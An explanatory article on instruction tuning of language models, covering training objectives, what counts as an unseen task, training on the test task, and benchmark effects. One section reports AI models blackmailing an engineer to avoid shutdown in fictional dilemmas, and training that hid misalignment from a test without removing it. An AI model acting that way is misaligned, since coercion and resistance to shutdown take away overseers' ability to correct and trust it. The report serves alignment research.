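# Instruction tuning on many tasks: effects on benchmark performance and robustness of language models

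## How a language model is tuned on many instructed tasks

Instruction tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on a large collection of tasks, such as translation, summarisation and question answering, each phrased as an instruction in ordinary language. The hope is that the model will then carry out a task from its description alone, even one that was not in the collection. The method took its present shape in 2021, but most of its parts are older.

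### Pretraining and the text-to-text format

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining sets the network's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, by having it predict tokens in a huge body of unlabelled text. A model that has been pretrained but not yet tuned on instructions is called a *base model*.

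In most pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, used a variant for their model T5. They deleted 15% of the tokens in a passage, replaced each deleted run with a placeholder, and trained the model to write out the missing runs. For example, they might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The target would then be those two fragments, each after its placeholder.

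Instruction tuning inherited mainly its format from T5. Earlier systems that learned several tasks at once usually gave each task its own output layer or loss function. For T5, Raffel and colleagues instead turned every task into input text and target text. For translation, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the target is "Das ist gut." In natural language inference, a classification task that recurs throughout this literature, the model must decide whether a first sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The T5 version starts with the tag "mnli", the name of a dataset, and then gives a labelled premise, "I hate pigeons", and a labelled hypothesis about feelings of animosity towards pigeons. The target is the word "entailment". The researchers even turned similarity ratings between 1 and 5 into text by rounding them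 to the nearest 0.2 and training the model to write the digits. This format lets one model and one loss function handle every task, and researchers can add a task by adding more text.

T5 is an *encoder-decoder* model, whereas most current language models are *decoder-only*. Both are Transformers, networks that compute a weighted average over other positions for each position in a sequence, but they differ in which positions the average can include. In an encoder-decoder model, one stack of layers processes the whole input, with each position drawing on all the others, and a second stack generates the output token by token. A decoder-only model has a single stack that treats input and output as one sequence. Each position draws only on earlier ones, so the representation of a question's opening words does not depend on how the question ends.

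Raffel and colleagues compared the designs at equal computation, which allowed the encoder-decoder about twice as many parameters because each token passes through only one of its two stacks. The encoder-decoder averaged 83.28 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against 74.70 for the decoder-only model. Letting the single stack look both ways within the input raised its score to 81.82, so most of the gap came from the restricted view of the input. These models were small by later standards, and the field adopted decoder-only models anyway. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, compared the two designs again at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Decoder-only models made better use of computing power during pretraining overall. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks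 and ran considerably more efficiently. Much of the older evidence on instruction tuning comes from T5, and T5's encoder-decoder architecture alone is no reason to discount that evidence.

### From task tags to instructions

Once every task is written as text, training on many tasks at once only requires mixing their datasets. The first results were discouraging. In experiments by Raffel and colleagues, multitask training scored 81.42 on GLUE and 67.30 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, while pretraining followed by separate fine-tuning (further training on one task's examples) scored 83.28 and 71.36. Fine-tuning the multitask model on each task afterwards closed nearly all of the gap, so mixing tasks as a preparatory step did little harm but did not improve the scores.

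Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*, got better results by staying within question answering. They trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on eight datasets in four formats: copying an answer out of a passage, composing an answer in new words, choosing among options, and answering yes or no. The input had no tags, only the question followed by any options or passage, so the model had to infer from the wording what kind of answer to give. The single model performed on par with eight models each trained on one dataset. It also performed well on 12 datasets it had not trained on, though all of these used one of the same four formats.

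Neither design can express a new task. The tag "mnli" is useless for a task that was absent from training, and an input with no tag works only if the model can guess what is wanted. A description in ordinary language can express a new task, but base models respond badly to descriptions. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, did very well in *few-shot* testing, where the prompt contains some solved examples. It did much worse on several kinds of task in *zero-shot* testing, where the prompt contains none. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked their base model to translate "The dog runs" into French. It instead continued the sentence in English as "The dog runs after the cat", which is a reasonable guess about what text comes next.

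Two groups arrived at nearly the same remedy in 2021. Wei and colleagues, at Google, tuned a model they named FLAN. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, a large collaboration with many members from the BigScience project, tuned T0. Both models improved on their base models on most of the datasets kept out of training. The set-ups differ in ways that matter when their results disagree:

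| | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LaMDA-PT, decoder-only, 137 billion parameters | T5 with extra next-token training, encoder-decoder, 11 billion parameters |
| Datasets | 62 in 12 groups, minus whatever a given run holds out | 39 in training |
| Templates | Ten per dataset | About eight per dataset on average |
| Sampling limit | At most 30,000 examples per dataset, with a ceiling of 3,000 on sampling weight | Above 500,000 examples, a dataset counts as 500,000 divided by its number of templates |
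| Batch size | 8,192 tokens | 1,024 sequences, about a million input tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.001 |

T5 was first trained to fill gaps in text, a task that does not closely resemble writing answers. Webson and colleagues therefore built T0 from a version of T5 that had been trained on another 100 billion tokens with ordinary next-token prediction.

### The procedure

Both groups reused public datasets because writing dozens of tasks from scratch would have taken too much work. They then divided the tasks into *held-in* tasks, which went into the training *mixture*, and *held-out* tasks, which they kept for testing.

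The next step is to write *templates*, fixed wordings with slots for the fields of a raw example. A T0 template has an input part, a target part and often a list of answer words. One input template for inference is "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and its answer words are "yes", "maybe" and "no". Webson and colleagues collected templates through an open call from 36 contributors in eight countries. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand the wording. They dropped templates that required counting or indexing, so that a model quotes an answer from a passage instead of giving its position. Both collections also contain some templates that turn a task around (*input inversion*), for instance by asking for a film review.

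Filling in the slots renders each raw example as an instructed input and a target. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the targets more probable. With the sampling of tasks included, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim r}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_m}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_m}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\left(o_t\mid o_{<t},\,i\right)\right]$$

where

- $\theta$ is the set of model parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns under them;
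- $m$ is a training task, here one dataset, which the sampler picks with probability $r_m$;
- $z$ is a raw example from that task's dataset $D_m$, such as a premise, a hypothesis and a label;
- $\tau$ is a template from the task's set $P_m$;
- $i$ is the input text that $\tau$ makes from $z$, and $o$ is the target text, with tokens $o_1$ to $o_n$;
- $o_{<t}$ is the part of the target before token $t$.

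The term in brackets is the negative log-likelihood of the target. It is zero only if the model gives every target token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. At each position the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. The sum includes only target tokens, as in T0, which is never trained to generate the input. In a decoder-only model the instruction and the answer form one sequence, so the developer must decide whether to include the instruction's tokens too.

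An item from RTE, an inference dataset that appears in both projects, illustrates the whole process. The premise is the headline "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet", the hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq", and the label is "not entailed". Two templates from the T0 collection turn this item into two training pairs. The probabilities below are invented for the arithmetic, and each answer counts as a single token.

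| Rendered input | Target | Probability of target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no? | No | 0.6 | −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 |
| No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Question: Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq. True or False? | False | 0.3 | −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 |

The average loss is about 0.86. A training step changes the parameters to make "No" more likely after the first wording and "False" more likely after the second. Because the same label has a different target word in each case, a model cannot do well by memorising one word per label and has to use the wording of the question. Webson and colleagues in fact kept inference out of T0's training and used these templates for testing. FLAN was trained on inference data in runs that tested other abilities, and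 the loss in those runs is calculated in the same way.

Instruction tuning is much shorter than pretraining. Tuning FLAN took 30,000 steps, less than 2% of the number in pretraining, and about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

### Sampling with a cap

The rates $r_m$ still need values. The obvious choice is to pool all the examples and draw at random, which weights each dataset by its size. Raffel and colleagues could not do that, because their mixture included the gap-filling task, whose data dwarfed everything else. Their answer was *example-proportional mixing* with a cap. If dataset $m$ has $e_m$ examples and the cap is $K$, then

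$$r_m=\frac{\min(e_m,K)}{\sum_n \min(e_n,K)}$$

FLAN uses the same rule with a cap of $K$ = 3,000. In a mixture of two datasets, one with 30,000 examples and one with 1,000, sampling by raw size would draw from them at rates of 30,000/31,000 and 1,000/31,000, or about 97% and 3%. Under the cap, the large dataset counts as 3,000 examples, so the rates would be 3,000/4,000 and 1,000/4,000, or 75% and 25%.

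The cap also changes how often each example appears in training. In 4,000 draws from this capped mixture, an example in the small dataset appears once on average, and an example in the large one 0.1 times. This gives small tasks more weight, but it also repeats their examples more often, which increases the risk that the model memorises them. Datasets above the cap all get the same weight. In a FLAN run that trains on both, the question-answering sets OpenBookQA, with 4,957 training examples, and MultiRC, with 27,043, are weighted equally. CommitmentBank, an inference set with only 200 training examples, gets a fifteenth of the weight of either. Khashabi and colleagues went further and drew equally from every dataset regardless of size.

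### How an answer becomes a score

A tuned model outputs probabilities over tokens, which have to be converted into an answer that can be marked right or wrong on a benchmark. There are several ways to do this, and the same model can get different scores depending on the method.

In *free generation*, the model writes its own answer. Translation and summarisation require this, and a program measures how much the output overlaps with a reference text. In classification, the model may write something that isn't a permitted label, such as "hamburger" in reply to an inference question. Raffel and colleagues, who gave this example, counted any such answer as wrong, though they never saw one from their trained models. For multiple choice, Khashabi and colleagues instead matched the model's answer to the option that shared the most tokens with it.

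*Ranking* takes the permitted answers as given and asks which one the model finds most probable. For a set of options $C$, the prediction is

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c\in C}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(c_t\mid c_{<t},\,i\right)$$

T0's scores on its held-out tasks come from this method. It rules out invalid answers, so a model that would never have produced a usable label by itself can still score well. It also tends to penalize long options, because each additional token brings in another probability below one, and Webson and colleagues chose not to correct for length. Wei and colleagues point out that probability also spreads over different ways of saying the same thing. If a model puts 0.25 on "yes", 0.35 on other affirmative phrasings and 0.30 on "no", it clearly leans towards yes, but ranking "yes" against "no" returns "no".

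FLAN's classification inputs end with the word OPTIONS and a list of the allowed answers, in both training and testing, to show which wording the model should use. For an inference item, the list might be "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say". The list can be used whether the model generates an answer or ranks the options. It also gives the model information that a bare question lacks, so scores with and without a list are not strictly comparable.

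Since the same item can appear under many templates, researchers must also choose which scores to report. Wei and colleagues report the mean over templates and, separately, the test score of the template that did best on a development set. Webson and colleagues report the median and the spread. They refuse to pick a best template because doing so uses labelled examples from a task that is supposed to be new.

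### Preference training and reinforcement learning

In current models, other kinds of training usually follow instruction tuning, and people often don't distinguish between them, though they use different training signals. Instruction tuning gives the model a target text for each input and makes that text more probable. In training on human preferences, a person compares two replies to the same request and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies of the preferred kind. No one has to write the ideal reply, which helps with requests such as "explain this kindly", where no dataset holds a right answer.

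In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. Reinforcement learning can be combined with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Wei and colleagues cite as work at a similar scale to theirs, used both to produce outputs that human raters prefer.

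A released chat model's benchmark score reflects several stages of training. Measuring instruction tuning's contribution requires comparing a base model with the same model after instruction tuning alone. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, allow this comparison, which is one reason they are still useful evidence.

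## What counts as an unseen task

Any claim that instruction tuning helps with new tasks depends on what the developers kept out of the training mixture, and developers have used quite different criteria for this. A task called "unseen" may have the same form as thousands of training questions, or it may resemble nothing in the training data.

### Grades of novelty

A test item can be new in several respects. Suppose the test is RTE, the inference dataset that includes the headline about Iraq:

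| What is new | What the model has trained on |
|---|---|
| Examples | Other RTE items, with the same templates |
| Wording | RTE items, with other templates |
| Dataset | Other inference datasets, but not RTE |
| Task type | Translation, summarisation and so on, but no inference |
| Answer format | No task that asks for one of a few fixed labels |

The grades are not strictly ordered. A model that was never trained on inference items may still have been trained on thousands of yes-or-no questions, so a new task type can come with a familiar answer format. Conversely, prompting the model to write a hypothesis for an RTE premise gives a familiar dataset a new answer format.

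"Unseen" also usually means only that the task was absent from the tuning data. The base model has already been trained on a large amount of web text, and Webson and colleagues point out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is training data for question answering. They checked that the data for T0's held-out tasks had not leaked into the pretraining text. Such a check can find copied test items, but it can't establish that the base model was never trained on other examples of the task.

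### Four ways of holding tasks out

Wei and colleagues count a dataset as unseen only if the tuning mixture contains no dataset from any group it belongs to. To test inference, they remove all the inference datasets and tune the base model on the other groups. To test translation, they tune the base model again without the translation datasets, so FLAN is a family of models, one for each held-out group.

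They also remove some related groups. When they test inference, they drop paraphrase detection as well, and vice versa. Two sentences that paraphrase each other also entail each other, so a model trained to detect paraphrases has already been trained on part of inference. Similarly, they drop both reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning when they test a group that combines the two.

The rule keeps similar tasks out of training only if they are in the same group. ARC and OpenBookQA both consist of school science questions, but ARC belongs to closed-book question answering, where the model gets no passage to read, and OpenBookQA belongs to reading comprehension. A model can therefore train on OpenBookQA and be tested on ARC, and ARC still counts as unseen.

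For T0, Webson and colleagues grouped datasets by format because groups based on skill were too loose. "Commonsense" datasets, for instance, range from school science to American cultural norms. They excluded four task types from the training of a single model: inference, sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word is in use). They chose inference because most people find it intuitive without having been taught it. Since the same model is tested on all four types, training on one cannot help with another.

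However, T0 trained on paraphrase detection, which FLAN's rule forbids for a model that will be tested on inference. Webson and colleagues report that T0 beat FLAN on the inference sets RTE and CommitmentBank and lost on a third, ANLI, but only T0 had trained on paraphrase detection. T0++ is even harder to compare with FLAN because its training mixture adds most of SuperGLUE and the datasets used to evaluate GPT-3. That leaves only inference and BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks from many contributors, held out. T0++ also beat FLAN on COPA, a sentence-completion set, but it had already trained on sentence completion.

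*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used far more tasks, with 88 contributors supplying 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Some tasks reuse public datasets. Others come from intermediate steps in making a dataset, such as rating the quality of questions, or are invented, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task has a definition, averaging 57 words, compared with about 8 for a FLAN instruction. Most also have examples of right and wrong answers with short explanations. One or two other contributors reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds.

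For testing, the researchers set aside 12 categories containing 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They then removed every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English tests. Holding out categories alone would not have been enough, because tasks in different categories can use the same text. If one set of passages is used both for answering questions and for writing them, a model trained on either task has already been trained on the passages for the other.

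Wang and colleagues also gave the model less help with the form of the answer. FLAN's prompts list the permitted answers and T0's scores come from ranking them, but Wang and colleagues' model writes freely. Its answers are scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference answer in the same order. However, the standard prompt includes two solved examples, so the test is few-shot. Copying the output of an example scores 28.5 out of 100.

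T0 scored 32.3 on this test, barely above the 30.2 of its base model. Wang and colleagues tuned Tk-Instruct on their own collection, starting from a T5 model of the same size, and it scored 62.0. They suspect that T0 did badly because its training instructions had a very different style. Another of their experiments supports this. When the test prompts contained only definitions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on definitions scored 45.0, while a model whose training instructions each had one solved example and no definition scored 22.1. The test tasks were equally new to both models, so the difference came from the form of the instructions.

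In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) merged FLAN's datasets, T0's prompt collection, Super-NaturalInstructions and other material into a mixture of 1,836 tasks. The mixture excludes MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench, so they call both benchmarks held-out. But the mixture contains a lot of question answering, and four of the eight datasets in their held-in test suite are question-answering sets. Under FLAN's rule, MMLU would count as unseen only if the related question-answering groups were removed from the mixture. A collection that includes most public tasks leaves few whole task types to hold out, so its developers have to use a weaker standard of novelty.

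| Collection | Held out | Close material that can stay in training |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | One group per model, plus some neighbouring groups | Sentence completion, when the test is inference |
| T0 | Four task types, from one model | Paraphrase detection, when the test is inference |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 12 categories, plus tasks that share their source datasets | Related tasks built on other datasets |
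| Flan Collection | Two benchmarks | Other multiple-choice questions, when the test is MMLU |

### Sentence completion and inference

Webson and colleagues held out sentence completion because they thought it "possibly too similar" to inference. A completion item gives the start of a story and asks which ending follows, while an inference item asks whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Both tasks involve judging a candidate sentence against a text, although a completion ending only has to be likely, not certain. When Wei and colleagues tested inference, they removed paraphrase datasets from the training mixture but kept the completion datasets. The two groups disagreed about which task was too close to inference, and neither excluded both. Someone could settle this by tuning two models on mixtures that differ only in whether they include sentence completion, and testing both on inference.

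Another reason to doubt that sentence completion is an unseen task is that it closely resembles pretraining. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from T0's prompts for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, its median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%. The base model already had much of the ability, even though the tuning mixture did not include the task.

Training tasks can also be too different from test tasks. *GDPevo* (2026) tests whether AI agents improve with experience on business tasks. An agent can improve by reusing a template if the practice tasks demonstrate the test procedure, but if they have nothing in common with the test, a failure to improve is not evidence about the agent's ability to learn. To avoid both problems, *GDPevo* puts five practice tasks and five test tasks in the same business environment, spreads its rules across the practice tasks and recombines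 them in the test. It also specifies which scored points have a basis in the practice tasks, whereas the four collections above specify only what to leave out.

### Training on the test task

MMLU may not count as unseen for a model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this problem across whole generations of models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. *Training on the test task* means using knowledge of the coming test when choosing or preparing training data, much as a student practises on similar exam papers. It differs from *contamination*, in which items from the test itself get into the training data, as if the student had seen the actual paper.

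Developers look for contamination by comparing training texts with test items. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take improper shortcuts, cites work showing that string matching misses paraphrased test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) goes further, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. But even a perfect check for reused items would not flag new training questions written in the style of MMLU.

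Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers include instruction data in pretraining, and others choose their pretraining data by how it affects benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct method, which ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10% of tokens. A recent base model may therefore have been trained extensively on the test tasks before instruction tuning.

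To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. They then fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon$$

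where

- $A$ is the model's accuracy, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing;
- $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens;
- $c_e$ is the point on the log scale where accuracy starts to rise above guessing, and $\alpha$ is how steeply it rises after that;
- $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one;
- $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

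For two models with equal pretraining computation, every term except $\theta N$ and the noise is the same, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of being newer. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then tuned all 56 models on the same task-relevant data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, whose advantage fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both tests.

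The pretraining data of most recent models is secret, so the researchers could not check directly which tasks those models had been trained on. Instead, they tried to reproduce the gap between newer and older models by tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The tuned copies outscored the untuned originals by 8.6 and 22.3 points, slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. Tuning both the newer and older models on the task data shrank the gaps between them to 0.6 points. Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher after this heavy tuning, so it had not made all models look alike, and the equation fitted the scores better than before.

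Their most direct evidence on multiple choice comes from changing only the format. The usual tests on ARC and HellaSwag rank the possible answers by probability without listing them in the prompt, and newer models had no significant advantage on these. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. When they instead ranked MMLU answers without listing them, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorising MMLU's questions would not explain a lead on ARC that appears only when the options are listed. So an MMLU question may have new content for a model tuned on other multiple-choice questions, but the model has already practised choosing among listed options, and that skill accounts for a large part of the score.

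Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the best accuracy at each level of pretraining computation for models from before and after November 2023. About a sixth of the apparent improvement remained after equal tuning. Newer models also offer a practical gain that this comparison does not measure. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matches Llama 2 with 70 billion and is much cheaper to run.

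### Preparing every model before the test

If unequal practice distorts comparisons, equal practice should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, tuning every model on each benchmark's own training set. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Assuming no ties, two benchmarks on average rank about 88% of model pairs in the same order after equal tuning, up from 76%.

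Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The selection of benchmarks probably helped a little, because the researchers excluded six where tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The adjusted ranking shows which model is the best starting point for further training, but someone who wants to use a model as it comes needs the unadjusted score.

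Equal tuning requires suitable data, and the choice of data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose a method that needs no training set. It applies reinforcement learning to a single solved example, and then to the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding the model when its answer matches the majority of its attempts.

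Wang and Heckel applied this to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had tuned for reasoning. In published results the tuned versions led by about 27 points on average, but after the extra training the lead almost vanished. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs and kept a consistent advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their experiment shows that a short period of training on the benchmark's questions can produce most of the gains, but it does not fully separate familiarity from reasoning, because this training may also improve a base model's reasoning.

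### A case from alignment training

The same problem arises when developers train a model to behave safely. Anthropic had found that its Claude models and those of other companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in dilemmas similar to the test. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these, with about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

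The tuned model had already been trained on this kind of task, though not on the test dilemmas themselves. This training did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but does little to remove it.

Data that looked less like the test gave better results. It consisted of "difficult advice" conversations, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well on the original test as the 85-million-token set, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Released models provide similar but weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very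 different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways.

The advice data succeeded partly because of the last step in preparing it, not only because it was unlike the test. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without it, the tuned model still misbehaved 19% of the time, close to the 22% before tuning.

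## Where benchmark scores rise and where they do not

Early experiments in 2021 compared instruction-tuned models with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In zero-shot testing, FLAN (137 billion parameters) beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and T0 (11 billion) matched or beat it on 9 of 11. But GPT-3 differs from both in many ways besides tuning, and comparing each tuned model with its own base model gives a more mixed result.

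### FLAN and T0 against their own base models

Instruction tuning did not contribute to FLAN's wide lead over GPT-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, already scored 81.0, and FLAN averaged 80.2 over its templates. FLAN's count of 20 also relies on the template that scored best on a development set for each dataset, whereas T0's count uses the median over all prompts.

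Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT with the prompts that GPT-3's developers had written, because it responds poorly to instructions. They tried it both with and without solved examples:

| Dataset | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| English to French translation | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
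| ANLI, first round (inference, written to defeat models) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| IMDB (sentiment of longer film reviews) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |

The translation scores are in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the others are percentages of correct answers. On TriviaQA, translation and SST-2, the base model did about as well as FLAN once its prompt contained a few solved examples. The base model could already do these tasks, and tuning let it do them from an instruction alone. On ANLI, IMDB and StoryCloze, examples helped the base model much less, and FLAN stayed well ahead.

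T0 outscored its base model on all 11 held-out datasets, but the base model was barely better than random guessing. Across these datasets, the base model averaged 43.2%, T0 62.5% and random guessing 41.7% (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*). Webson and colleagues also tested T0 on 14 BIG-bench tasks, and at least one version of it beat Google's untuned comparison models on every task except StrategyQA.

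Instruction tuning also made models easier to train further. Wei and colleagues tried *prompt tuning*, which leaves the model fixed and trains only a short string of numerical inputs placed before the text. It worked better on FLAN than on the base model, in many cases by more than 10% when only 32 training examples were available. When Longpre and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on single tasks, an instruction-tuned T5 reached higher scores than the original T5, and did so sooner.

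### Tasks that are already language modelling

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Many of these tasks ask the model to complete a sentence or paragraph, and Wei and colleagues argue that instructions are largely redundant there. In HellaSwag, for example, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a description. A base model can rank the options by how likely each is to come next, which it learned to estimate in pretraining.

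Where instruction tuning lowered scores on these tasks, the drop was mostly small. FLAN scored 56.4 on HellaSwag, compared with 57.0 for the base model, and 67.3 on Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, compared with 68.3.

T0's median on HellaSwag is a more extreme case. It falls 24 points, from 57.93% without the instruction to 33.65% with it, when guessing gives 25%. The instruction is therefore harmful here rather than merely redundant. Perhaps the added wording separates the description from its ending, so that the right ending is no longer the most natural next text.

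Other results fit the explanation less well. Removing the instruction made no substantial difference to T0's score on Winogrande (62.15%), although that task can also be written as an unfinished sentence. FLAN gained almost 13 points on StoryCloze, which also asks for a continuation. A task's resemblance to pretraining makes a gain from tuning less likely but does not predict the result for a given dataset.

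One of FLAN's worst results was on ReCoRD, where the model must fill a gap in a sentence about a news article. FLAN scored 67.8, while the base model scored 87.6 with one solved example in its prompt, and GPT-3 scored 90.2 with none. Tuning can therefore greatly reduce performance on this kind of task.

### The disagreement over model size

Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment on base models of five sizes. Tuning substantially raised scores on held-out tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Webson and colleagues, however, found that a version of T0 with 3 billion parameters improved on its base model.

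Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. Webson and colleagues point instead to differences between the two projects. T0 started from an encoder-decoder model pretrained by filling gaps in text, and its prompts varied more in length and style. One prompt, for example, is written as if by an administrator of the question site Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

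Later evidence counts against the capacity explanation. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on up to 1,836 tasks from the Flan Collection. Only the smallest model did better on MMLU with fewer tasks than with all of them, and T5-Base, which has roughly 250 million parameters, was still improving at 1,836. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,836 should have far exceeded the capacity of T5-Base. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Flan Collection contains many multiple-choice questions and MMLU is less novel than FLAN's held-out tasks.

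Wang, Roberts and colleagues tested the architecture and the pretraining method directly. They pretrained six models on 168 billion tokens each, with roughly equal computation, and then tuned them all on T0's mixture. The decoder-only models had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoder models 11 billion. These are their average accuracies on T0's held-out datasets, where guessing gives 41.7%:

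| Architecture | Pretraining | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Next token | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Decoder-only, looking both ways within the input | Next token, after a given opening | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Next token, after a given opening | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Decoder-only | Filling gaps | not tested | 50.3 |
| Decoder-only, looking both ways within the input | Filling gaps | not tested | 55.2 |
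| Encoder-decoder | Filling gaps | not tested | 60.6 |

Of the six combinations of architecture and pretraining objective, the one T0 uses, an encoder-decoder pretrained to fill gaps, did best by a wide margin. Neither the architecture nor the objective was enough alone, since the encoder-decoder did worst of the six when pretrained to predict the next token, and gap-filling did not help the ordinary decoder-only model. T0's design therefore helps to explain its large gains.

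It does not explain why FLAN's small models got worse. The ordinary decoder-only model in this experiment has the same general design as FLAN and is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter FLAN model, yet tuning improved it by 9 points. The same model also rose from 44.2 to 50.4 on a second collection of about 30 datasets, where guessing gives roughly 33%, so it started above chance and had room to get worse. Three of those datasets were also in T0's training mixture, which is too few to account for much of the rise.

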